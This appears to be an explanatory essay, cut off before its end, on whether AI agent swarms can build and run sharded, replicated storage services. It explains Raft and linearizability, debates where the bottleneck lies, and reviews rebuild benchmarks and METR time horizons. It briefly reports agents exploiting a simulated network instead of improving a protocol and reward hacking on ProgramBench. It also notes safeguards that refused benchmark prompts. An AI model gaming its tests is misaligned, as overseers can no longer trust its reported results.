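# How far AI agent swarms can build and maintain distributed services, and where the bottleneck lies

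## What a sharded, replicated storage service has to do

A distributed storage service keeps data on many machines and lets its users treat them as one. It has to keep giving correct answers while those machines crash, restart and lose contact with one another. *Amazon DynamoDB* (Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) describes one such service, which peaked at 89.2 million requests per second during Amazon's Prime Day sale in 2021. Groups of AI coding agents now write large programs with little human help, and judging whether they can also build and maintain a storage service requires knowing what such a service does.

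Most of the explanation uses a small example, a key-value store where a client can put a value under a key and later get it back. Nine machines run the store, in three groups of three. The first group is machines A, B and C.

### Shards and replicas

The store splits its keys into shards, which are subsets such as all the keys that begin with "a". MIT's *6.5840 Lab 5* (2025), a course assignment in which students build such a store, gives performance as the reason for splitting. Each group handles requests for only a few shards and the groups work in parallel, so total throughput grows in proportion to the number of groups. Suppose the example has twelve shards, four to a group. Having more shards than groups lets an operator shift load in fairly small amounts. A table called the configuration records which group serves which shard, and clients consult it to find the right group.

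Sharding does not protect data from crashes. A crash is more likely with nine machines than with one, and without copies, each crash would lose part of the data. So every group keeps three copies, or replicas, of each of its shards, one per machine.

To keep working with f replicas down, a group needs at least 2f + 1 replicas. Suppose the group has n replicas, and a write must reach q of them before the service reports success. If up to f replicas may be down, the service cannot wait for more than n − f replies, so q ≤ n − f. Any two sets of q replicas must also share at least one member, or a later operation could consult a set that never received the write. That requires 2q > n. Together, these conditions give 2(n − f) > n, or n > 2f, so the smallest possible group has n = 2f + 1 and q = f + 1, a bare majority. Three replicas tolerate one crash and five tolerate two. Four replicas still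 tolerate only one, because a majority of four is three. This assumes that a faulty machine stops; tolerating machines that send false answers requires stronger measures.

### One order of operations

Copies are useful only if they stay the same. If two clients write different values to one key at the same time, replica A may receive the writes in one order and replica B in the other, leaving the two copies permanently different. A consensus protocol is a set of rules that replicas follow to agree on a single order of writes despite crashes and delays. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, a protocol designed to be easier to learn than its predecessor, Paxos.

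Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader, elected by a majority of replicas. Clients send commands to the leader, which appends each one to a log and sends the new entry to the other replicas. Once a majority has stored the entry, it is committed, and the leader executes the command and replies to the client. All replicas execute the same log in the same order, so they arrive at the same data. If a replica receives no message from the leader for a set time, typically a few hundred milliseconds, it becomes a candidate in a new election. Replicas don't vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than their own. A committed entry is stored on a majority and a new leader needs votes from a majority, so at least one voter has the entry and will reject any candidate that lacks it.

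An entry stored on a majority of replicas is not necessarily committed, as Ongaro and Ousterhout show with an example of five replicas. In term 2, replica 1 leads and copies an entry to replica 2 before crashing. Replica 5 wins the election for term 3 with votes from replicas 3 and 4, writes a different entry at the same position in its own log, and crashes. Replica 1 returns, wins the next election and resumes copying its old entry to replica 3, so three of the five replicas now hold it. If replica 1 then crashes again, replica 5 can still win an election, because its last entry has a later term number, and it will overwrite the entry on those three replicas. If replica 1 had reported success once three replicas held the entry, the client's write would be lost. Raft avoids this by counting copies only for entries from the leader's current term. Older entries become committed when a later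 entry from the current term does.

Durability is the guarantee that an acknowledged write will not be lost. In Raft, each replica saves its log, current term and latest vote to stable storage before it answers a message. Suppose the example store skipped this step. A and B acknowledge a write that they hold only in memory, and C has not received it. B loses power and restarts empty, then A crashes. B and C are a majority, so they elect a leader and continue without the write. A replica that loses its record of a vote can also vote twice in one term and help elect two leaders.

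Saving data to a disk takes several steps. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes ShardStore, which keeps shards of customers' data on disk inside Amazon S3. For a single put, ShardStore writes the data, then an index entry that points to the data, then a record of where the new piece of index lies. It also updates a marker for each region of disk it has written to. The put is durable only once both the data and the index entry are on disk. Amazon designed S3 for "eleven nines" of durability (99.999999999%) and relies on copies across machines to achieve this, so a disk left inconsistent by a crash mainly causes heavy repair traffic. ShardStore has more than 40,000 lines of code, compared with about 2,000 for Ongaro and Ousterhout's own implementation of Raft.

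### A read that returns the old value

Linearizability is the strongest guarantee such a store can provide for single keys. *Linearizability* (Herlihy and Wing, 1990) gave the standard definition, in which each operation appears to take effect at one instant between its request and its reply, and operations that do not overlap keep their order. More formally, in a history H of requests and replies, e₁ <ᴴ e₂ means that the reply to e₁ comes before the request for e₂. H is linearizable if its operations can be arranged in a one-at-a-time order that respects every e₁ <ᴴ e₂ and in which a correct single copy could have produced the replies that clients actually received. Operations still waiting for a reply may count as done or as never having happened.

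The example store can break this promise with two operations on one key, x, which starts at 0.

| Step | Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client 1 asks to set x to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A and B store the write; the message to C is late | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Client 1 receives confirmation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Client 2 asks for x, and C alone answers "0" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The write got its reply at step 3, before client 2 asked for anything, so any acceptable ordering puts the write first, and a correct store would return 1 instead of 0. If client 2 had asked before step 3, the two operations would have overlapped and either answer would have been acceptable. The write was handled correctly, since two of the three replicas, A and B, accepted it. The mistake was letting C answer the read alone, because any two replicas would have included A or B.

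A test on one machine would pass. If it starts a single replica, there is no other copy to fall behind. If it starts all three, the message to C normally arrives in a small fraction of a second, so a test that writes and then reads finds 1 everywhere. But *LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025) notes that Raft's followers learn of a commit only from the leader's later messages, so they trail the leader even when nothing is wrong. A client sees this lag only when the network is slow and a read is badly timed.

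Something close to this happened in etcd, a small store that other systems use for coordination. In 2014 the blogger Aphyr ran an etcd cluster while repeatedly cutting the network between its nodes. In one run, a client changed a key from 1 to 4 and got confirmation, and another client then read 1. The stale value came from an old leader. etcd let any node that still acted as leader answer reads from its own copy, and a leader cut off from most of the nodes can keep acting as leader for some time while its successor accepts writes. Raft permits this because it forbids two leaders only within the same term. Consul, a similar product, had the same flaw, and its developers responded by cutting a timeout from one second to 300 milliseconds. Aphyr objected that a process can pause for longer than that. The etcd team later made linearizable reads the default, and when Jepsen, Aphyr's testing project,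 examined version 3.4.3, it found no stale reads in default operation under crashes, clock errors, network cuts or membership changes.

Raft's original remedy has the leader check with a majority before answering each read, which adds a network round trip. The alternative is a lease, a period during which the leader may answer alone because no successor will commit new writes. Davis and colleagues found that replacing the check with their own kind of lease raised one system's throughput from about 1,000 to about 10,000 writes per second. They also list stale-read bugs in the lease code of two widely used Raft implementations, reported in 2016 and 2024 and still open when they wrote. Elections are frequent enough for such bugs to matter. MongoDB's hosted service has about 200,000 replica groups, half of which go through an election each week, and half of those elections are unplanned.

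Some services offer both kinds of read. Elhemali and colleagues explain that in DynamoDB, only the leader answers "strongly consistent" reads, while any replica may answer "eventually consistent" ones. Step 4 would be correct behavior for a customer who chose eventually consistent reads, so whether the history above contains a bug depends on what the service promised.

### Replacing machines and moving shards

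Herlihy and Wing also proved that a system is linearizable exactly when each object in it is. The three groups in the example store can therefore handle single-key operations without communicating with one another, as long as each key belongs to only one group at a time. While the service runs, though, the machines in a group change and shards move between groups.

When C seems to be dead and the operator replaces it with D, the machines cannot all switch to the new membership list at the same instant. Suppose A still uses the old list (A, B, C), B already uses the new one (A, B, D), and C was slow rather than dead. A and C are a majority of the old list, and B and D are a majority of the new one, so each pair can elect a leader for the same term and accept writes that the other pair never receives. Ongaro and Ousterhout show the same danger for a group growing from three machines to five.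 Raft addresses this with an intermediate stage in which every decision needs a majority of each list. New machines first copy the log without a vote, so the group does not have to wait for them to catch up. Jepsen found that the database RethinkDB could lose data when the network split during a membership change.

Moving a shard raises a similar problem one level up, because two groups might serve the same shard at once. MIT suggests that the program in charge of the move, the controller, proceed as follows:

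1. Freeze the shard at the old group, which from then on refuses writes to it.
2. Copy the shard to the new group.
3. Delete it from the old group.
4. Publish the new configuration, so that clients can find the shard.

The order matters. If the controller published the new configuration first and left the old group untouched, one client could write to the new group while another, still using the old configuration, read the previous value from the old group. The order above prevents this because the old copy is gone before the controller publishes the new configuration.

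A configuration change can also fail partway through. Messages can arrive late or out of order, so each carries its configuration number, and groups reject those with an outdated number. The controller may crash after freezing a shard, leaving it so that nobody can write to it. MIT suggests storing the intended configuration before starting the change, so that a second controller can find it and finish the job. If the first controller was only disconnected and comes back, groups can use the same numbers to reject its outdated messages.

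DynamoDB, a commercial service, continually splits and moves its partitions (its name for shards) as tables grow or traffic increases, and it automatically replaces unhealthy replicas.

### Agents, and the steps to live traffic

A language model on its own only produces text. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model in a loop with tools. The model chooses an action, such as reading a file or running a test, and receives the result as input for its next choice. The software that runs this loop, called the harness, supplies instructions and context, carries out the actions, tracks the state of the work and determines when to stop. Changing the harness around the same model can matter a great deal, and the paper cites a sixfold difference on one benchmark. A swarm is a group of agents working on one project at the same time, often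 with some of them planning and assigning work to the others.

Whoever builds the example store, people or agents, has roughly these steps to get through between the idea and live traffic:

1. Specify what the store must do, for instance that every put and get is linearizable and that acknowledged writes survive one crash in each group.
2. Divide the work into parts that can proceed side by side, such as elections, the disk format and the shard controller.
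3. Write the code.
4. Test it under faults, with crashes, lost messages and network cuts arranged on purpose.
5. Prove, with a computer checking the argument, that no ordering of events can violate the specification.
6. Tune it for speed and cost, for instance by making reads cheaper.
7. Change it as users ask for new features and as bugs come to light.
8. Migrate existing data and traffic from whatever system came before, while customers keep using it.
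9. Run it, which includes replacing machines, moving shards and dealing with failures.

In real projects, these steps overlap. When Bornholt and colleagues wrote about ShardStore in 2021, it already held hundreds of petabytes of customers' data. It was still gradually replacing the older storage software, and its engineers were still changing the code and deploying each new version worldwide.

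## What "bottleneck" means here, and the rival answers

A bottleneck is the step that most limits whether, or how fast, a whole job gets done. People who write about coding agents use the word in three senses, often without saying which. They may mean the step that takes the most time or money, the step where attempts fail most often, or the step where work has to wait for a person's decision.

Suppose agents are building the nine-machine store. They might spend most of their budget on fault tests that run for days, while most of their attempts fail because the shard controller mishandles a crash during a shard move. They might need a person for only one decision, whether a read may ever return an old value, and that could take ten minutes. Cheaper computing would cut the cost of the tests but wouldn't fix the controller.

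In real projects, too, the bottleneck can be a different step depending on which sense of the word is meant. Burgelin and colleagues, whose agents designed a consensus protocol at the Swiss university EPFL, report that formalizing and verifying it used 91% of all tokens, the small pieces of text used to measure model use. That made verification the bottleneck in cost. But the researchers also needed human judgment to choose which failures the protocol should tolerate and to interpret its speed measurements, and those steps used far fewer tokens. The bottleneck in cost can also depend on whether cost is measured in tokens or money. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a swarm at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, in which the planner produced a small fraction of the tokens but about two-thirds of the bill, because it ran on a more expensive model.

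Retrying a step that often fails can still produce a success, but it takes longer. If each attempt takes t hours and succeeds with probability p, independently of earlier attempts, the average time to a success is t/p. For example, a hypothetical ten-hour step that succeeds one time in five takes 50 hours on average. Retrying works only if a person or a test can recognize a success. If the tests can't distinguish a data store that loses writes from one that doesn't, more attempts won't help.

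### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from the study of parallel computers, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If a share P of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes S times faster, where

S = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/s).

In a made-up project of 100 hours, coding takes 30. If agents make the coding 20 times faster, it takes 1.5 hours and the project takes 71.5, which is only about 1.4 times faster overall. If coding took no time, the project would be 1.43 times faster.

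Suppose also that 40 of the other 70 hours go to testing. Testing then rises from 40% of the original project to 56% of the shorter one. Halving it would save 20 hours, whereas making the coding another ten times faster would save less than an hour and a half. The law also assumes that faster coding leaves the other steps unchanged, which may overstate the gain. If agents write so much more code that testing grows from 40 hours to 60, the project takes 91.5 hours, and the time saved falls from 28.5 hours to 8.5.

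Real figures show a similar pattern. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before many people used such tools. They estimate that developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), but only 1.3 times as many releases.

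The three economists attribute the gap to the people who still review changes and prepare releases after the code is written. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. Elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value this far below 1 means that more AI-written code does little to reduce the need for people. The data measure quality only indirectly and leave out most software that companies build for internal use, so an internal storage service might show a different gap.

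The distributed-systems blogger muratbuffalo (2026), in a review also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, put the figures for commits and releases into Amdahl's formula and got a P of 32% to 36% for all three generations of tools. At 35%, even infinitely fast coding would multiply releases by only about 1.5. The translation is helpful but loose, because Amdahl's law concerns time and these are counts. The result also depends on what one counts. For the latest tools, using lines of code instead of commits gives a P of about 24% and a ceiling of 1.3, while using pull requests (proposed changes that await review) gives about 38% and a ceiling of 1.6.

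P can change. Demirer and colleagues expect the limit to loosen if models write code that needs less review or take over later stages themselves. How much it could loosen depends on what is holding those stages back, and people who build with agents or study them disagree about that.

### Checking, or knowing what to check

In *Closing the verification loop*, Keles, Menon and colleagues at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, argue that checking is the bottleneck. Their first premise is that agents write code faster than any team can review it. The second is that the worst errors in a distributed service appear only when faults strike at particular moments, so unit tests miss them and reviewers usually do too. The third is that an agent that gets a clear pass or fail within seconds can repair most of its own mistakes. If this is right, people can hand over whatever they can check automatically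 but have to stay involved in the rest. The engineers, who built two data systems this way, also say that better models can't make up for weak checks.

They acknowledge that incomplete checks can make people confident in a system that behaves wrongly. Their remedy is to monitor the running service and add checks when it behaves unexpectedly. Datadog sells monitoring products. For storage, this remedy may come too late, since monitoring might reveal a lost write only after the last copy is gone.

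Those who see specification and expert judgment as the limit argue mainly that a check compares a service with a stated requirement, and somebody has to get that requirement right. Burgelin and colleagues add that a mistake in the requirement may not cause a check to fail. Their agents wrote proofs in Lean, which confirms that a proof matches the formal statement, but a person must confirm that the statement describes the actual protocol. The agents also found a shortcut that exploited the simulated network without improving the protocol, and people had to notice and remove it. Burgelin and colleagues conclude that the person in charge needs to be an expert in consensus.

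kellabyte, in *Building A Distributed SQL Database in 30 Days with AI*, reaches a similar view from building HoloStore, a replicated key-value store, with OpenAI's Codex. The builder had never written Rust, the project's programming language, and reviewed little of the code. What they brought was knowledge of how databases ought to behave, and they repeatedly found that versions described as "feature complete" were closer to prototypes. The post's list of ways in which human direction mattered is weaker evidence, because Codex wrote it at the builder's request.

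These two answers overlap, because making requirements explicit enough to check could count as either checking or specification. Keles and colleagues estimate that this work takes two to three times the mental effort of writing the code, and in their projects people defined the requirements. The two answers still disagree about whether, once the requirements are clear, building good enough checks remains the hard part or agents can mostly do it themselves.

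### Better coordination, or better models

Cursor's answer is that the bottleneck is coordination and context. Lin describes a large task as a tree, with the goal at the root and small pieces of work at the leaves. An agent working alone has to keep the whole tree in its context, the limited amount of text that a model can consider at once. It either loses track of the goal or does its current piece of work badly. With more agents, planners that have no information about one another build the same thing twice, and workers make conflicting edits to the same files. On this view, if the models stay the same, how the work is divided should determine how much they can do.

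Cursor tested this by giving an old and a new version of its swarm the same models and the same four hours to rebuild the database SQLite. The new version passed 73% to 85% of a held-out test suite, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. This is good evidence that coordination matters for this task. But poor coordination may not always make a swarm fail. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, the old swarm also passed the whole suite eventually, using more than six times as much code as the new one. In that case, the main harm from poor coordination was extra code that someone would later have to maintain.

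The swarm also had 835 pages of documentation describing what SQLite does, whereas builders of a new service often lack such a description. Lin ends by calling "the right description of intent" the scarce thing, which is closer to Burgelin and colleagues' position than to a theory about coordination.

Others see model capability as the limit and expect it to recede quickly. Their case rests largely on trends like those the research institute Epoch AI tracks. On Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test in which models rebuild whole programs, Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours on one that Epoch AI thinks would take an unaided engineer 2 to 17 weeks. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, reached 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1. The conclusion follows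 only if people now step in because models fall short, not because those steps require a person in principle, and if progress on benchmarks carries over to the steps where people step in.

HoloStore lends this some support. kellabyte's first two attempts, with Claude Code, failed at changing the cluster's membership and moving shards. The third, directed by the same person, used Codex 5.2 and then 5.3 and got much further. The builder also writes that the agents could not have debugged their own concurrency errors without correctness tests, so the project also supports the view that checking is the bottleneck.

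The doubtful premise is that progress carries over. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general capability index. A single index can also hide differences between kinds of work. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) found that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. The blogger thezvi says in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. If that impression is right, a more capable model may still need an equally careful specification.

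### The organization around the agents

Finished code can go unused for a long time. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed of human and organizational change limits AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities does. Two of the three set out the underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, so their position is partly about capability too.

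Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years, partly because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues object to ending the analysis there and want to ask whether testing itself could become faster. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer similarly advises companies to find out where people spend too much time and see how AI could help there.

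The essay doesn't discuss storage services, but its argument applies to them fairly easily. A correct, well-tested storage service may still have to wait for a security review, for a team that knows how to run it and for customers who agree to move their data. Writing the code faster doesn't shorten these delays. But some exist because nobody yet trusts the code. Better checks would shorten those, and an advocate of checking could fairly say that the organization was never the real obstacle.

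### Observations that would tell them apart

Each answer makes a prediction that could turn out wrong.

| Proposed bottleneck | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Checking (Keles and colleagues) | Agents with a better model but weak tests build a service that runs for years under real faults without losing data. |
| Specification and judgment (Burgelin and colleagues; kellabyte) | A person with no background in distributed systems makes a short request, and experts who examine the result find nothing important to change. |
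| Coordination and context (Lin) | One agent working alone matches a well-organized swarm on a very large program, in quality and cost. |
| Model capability (readings of Epoch AI's results) | Newer models score higher on benchmarks, but with the same harness and tests they fail at the same steps and need as many human corrections. |
| Organizations (Kapoor and colleagues) | A company removes its approvals and waiting periods, and agent-built services reach users no sooner because they keep failing their tests. |

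Clean observations of this kind are rare because most projects change several things at once. kellabyte switched models after two failed attempts had shown where the hard parts were, so the third attempt may also have had better directions. Cursor's comparison kept the models fixed, but its engineers had changed many parts of the swarm, including the system that merges the agents' work. The comparison therefore supports the view that coordination in general is the bottleneck, but it doesn't show which change made the difference.

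## How large a program agents can rebuild alone

The argument that model capability is the bottleneck relies partly on tests in which agents rebuild existing programs. These tests isolate the coding step fairly well because the original program already defines what the new one should do. Researchers have run them on tools of a few hundred lines and on a compiler that can build Linux.

### Copying a program from its behavior

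MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, gives an agent a command-line program that it can run but not read. The agent also gets documentation and some example tests, but no internet access. It must write a new program that produces exactly the same output. The 25 targets include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression.

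Each target has hundreds to thousands of tests. On average, Epoch AI hides 34% of them from the agent, since an agent that saw them all could store the expected answers in a table. The agent can score its work against the visible tests without ending the session. Final scoring happens in a separate environment that lacks the original program, so a solution that calls the original fails. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. In a trial where Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none managed to cheat under the current setup.

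In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest. Failed attempts still typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

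Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI acknowledges that this doesn't strictly solve the task, but considers the copy near-perfect. An attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

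Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard drops the small programs and keeps 15 medium and large ones, each of which the agent must rebuild in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Each attempt may use up to 10 billion tokens and seven days, so a 19-day run would no longer be allowed. Its scores aren't comparable with the June figures, which included the small, easier programs. The June figures also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they probably understate what agents can do now.

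### Remembering the original

The targets are open-source programs whose code was probably in the models' training data. If an agent's model has memorized how gotree works, rebuilding it is easier than the benchmark suggests.

Epoch AI addressed this worry by screening for memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs for which the screen found no sign of memorization, and failed to rebuild others for which it did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization did not dominate the results but may have contributed. This seems fair. A model could also have learned a program's general design without being able to recite its code, which a screen for recitation might miss.

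*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark, tested nine models on rebuilding 200 open-source programs. One variant required a different programming language from the original's, which makes remembered code harder to reuse. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and barely changed for the rest. If the models had mainly been reproducing remembered code, all of their scores would probably have fallen.

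Memory could help with a storage service too. Raft has several open-source implementations, and an agent that has seen them doesn't have to work out leader elections from scratch. Memory would help less with the new parts of the service, such as an unusual rule for moving shards.

### Why ProgramBench scores were so much lower

When the ProgramBench paper appeared in May 2026, none of the nine models tested had fully rebuilt any of its 200 programs. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. A month later, however, it solved 56% of MirrorCode.

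Program size can't fully explain the failures on ProgramBench. The benchmark includes very large programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, but no agent solved even the smallest target, which has only 212 lines.

Feedback is probably a more important difference. In ProgramBench, the agent never sees the tests. It can run the original program and compare outputs, but it has to think of the inputs itself. In MirrorCode, the agent sees about two-thirds of the tests and can fix whatever fails.

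Requiring a perfect score makes this difference matter more, because a nearly correct program can have almost no chance of counting as solved. The median ProgramBench target has 770 tests. If a program passes each test independently with probability p, it passes all of them with probability p⁷⁷⁰, which is about 46% for p = 99.9% and about 0.04% for p = 99%. The true odds are better than this because real failures cluster, with one mistake often breaking many tests.

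The agents also stopped early. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program, and GPT 5.4 used a median of 17 commands. The rules allowed six hours and 1,000 steps, but agents chose to submit in 98.1% of runs. Yang, Lieret and colleagues take this as a sign that the limits did not hold the models back. The agents may also have had little reason to think their work was unfinished, because they saw no failed tests.

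Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramGym*, tried making an agent continue. Their harness works in rounds:

1. An analyst explores the original program and writes down how it behaves.
2. An implementer, working in a separate session, writes code from those notes without access to the original.
3. The analyst compares the two programs and lists the differences for the implementer to fix.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat a fixed number of times. If a version won't compile even after a retry, the harness goes back to the last version that compiled. With this harness, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B passed 55.71% of ProgramBench's tests, up from 34.87%. Training the model on similar tasks, without the new harness, raised its score only to 42.84%, and doing both gave 56.25%. So most of the improvement came from the harness. These scores are shares of tests passed, so they don't show that the harness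 would copy any program perfectly.

The ProgramBench paper, dated May 6, reported that no model had solved any of its tasks. By May 12, its co-author Kilian Lieret had announced the first solution in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026). He reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded at two reasoning settings, writing C in one case and Python in the other.

Later scores on ProgramBench require some caution. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs another coding benchmark, notes that the ProgramBench team found agents reward hacking, or raising their scores in ways that defeat the purpose of the test, even with the internet blocked while they worked. Claude Fable 5's scores have a different problem, because its safeguards refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from June 2026, reports a fallback rate of 100% on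 ProgramBench, so a score published under Fable 5's name may be a poor measure of Fable 5's ability.

### A C compiler from sixteen agents

Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini attempted something larger in February 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust over two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It can also compile the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

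The agents produced 140 million tokens of output, or about 1,400 for every line in the finished compiler. A line of code takes perhaps a dozen tokens, so nearly all of the output went into things other than the final code, such as reasoning, debugging and code that later sessions replaced.

No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, worked on the task, merged its changes with the other agents' and started again in a fresh session. Carlini left the compiler's code to the agents and put most of the effort into the tests and the rest of their environment. He argues that the tests have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. This supports Keles and colleagues' claim that checking is the bottleneck, although Carlini was describing a compiler rather than a distributed service.

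The tests also determined how much work the agents could do in parallel. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. But the Linux kernel was effectively one giant test, so having 16 agents didn't help. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini's solution was to use GCC, an established C compiler, as an oracle, or a reference for checking whether an output is right. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it failed, the test program could switch some of the agents' files to GCC and try again to narrow down which ones caused the failure. This let different agents fix bugs in different files. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, which took an additional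 search to find.

The compiler had serious limits:

- **Slow output.** Even with all its optimizations on, the compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimizations off.
- **Missing parts.** Linux needs some 16-bit code to start on x86. The agents' version came to more than 60 kilobytes, against a limit of 32, so the compiler calls GCC for this step. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a runnable program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.
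- **Incomplete coverage.** It builds many projects but not all, and Carlini doesn't consider it a drop-in replacement for a real compiler.
- **Fixes that broke other things.** Late in the project, new features and bug fixes frequently broke functions that had worked before. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, but still could not remove several of the limits above.

Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities. Among the earlier models tested on the same task, Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a working compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't build any large real project. This progress between models is evidence that model capability is the bottleneck, though the result also depended on a person who knew how to break one impossible test into many manageable ones.

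For a storage service, the breakages are more worrying than the slow code. An operator can measure slow code and decide whether to tolerate it, but a fix to leader elections that breaks shard moves might lose data before anyone notices. The risk recurs because a service needs fixes for as long as it runs.

### How long a task agents can finish

Rebuilds differ so much in size and kind that it would help to have a common scale. METR uses the time that a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR gives the agent many tasks and fits a curve to the results:

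P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t)),

where t is the human time and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the agent's results. The probability is one half when a = b ln t, so the horizon is e^(a/b). It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, and says nothing directly about how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete.

By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and advises against taking the figure literally. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

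The uncertainty comes mainly from a shortage of long tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that few such tasks remained for the newest models. Adding more is expensive because someone has to design a task that takes a skilled person several days, pay people to attempt it and find a way to score the result automatically. For many of the longest tasks, METR relies on estimates of how long a person would take.

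Even if human times were accurate, a tenfold increase in task length would not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon can grow quickly from 2 to 30 minutes without a comparable gain in ability.

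METR published new results in November 2026. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Deciding which failures to test for in the storage service takes some of the same judgment.

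In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects more broadly that automatic scoring favors neat tasks over the messy ones people do at work. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR partly agrees, saying that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that a two-hour task is one a newcomer to the project could do in two hours.

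The gotree run shows how much the kind of task matters. Epoch AI estimates that the work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week, far more than the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. The run used a newer model, Opus 4.7, but that alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The agent also had a working original and a large set of tests, and gotree's 40 commands probably let it do much of the work in small pieces. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task.

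### What a storage service lacks

The targets in MirrorCode and ProgramBench and the C compiler can all run on a single machine and be judged by their output. The same is true of SQLite, which Cursor's swarm rebuilt. The nine-machine store differs from them in three ways that make an agent's mistakes harder to find.

First, its behavior depends on several processes and the network between them. Each machine can run its code correctly while the group gives a wrong answer, as when C alone answered a read. The order in which messages arrive is effectively part of the input, and a client can't control it.

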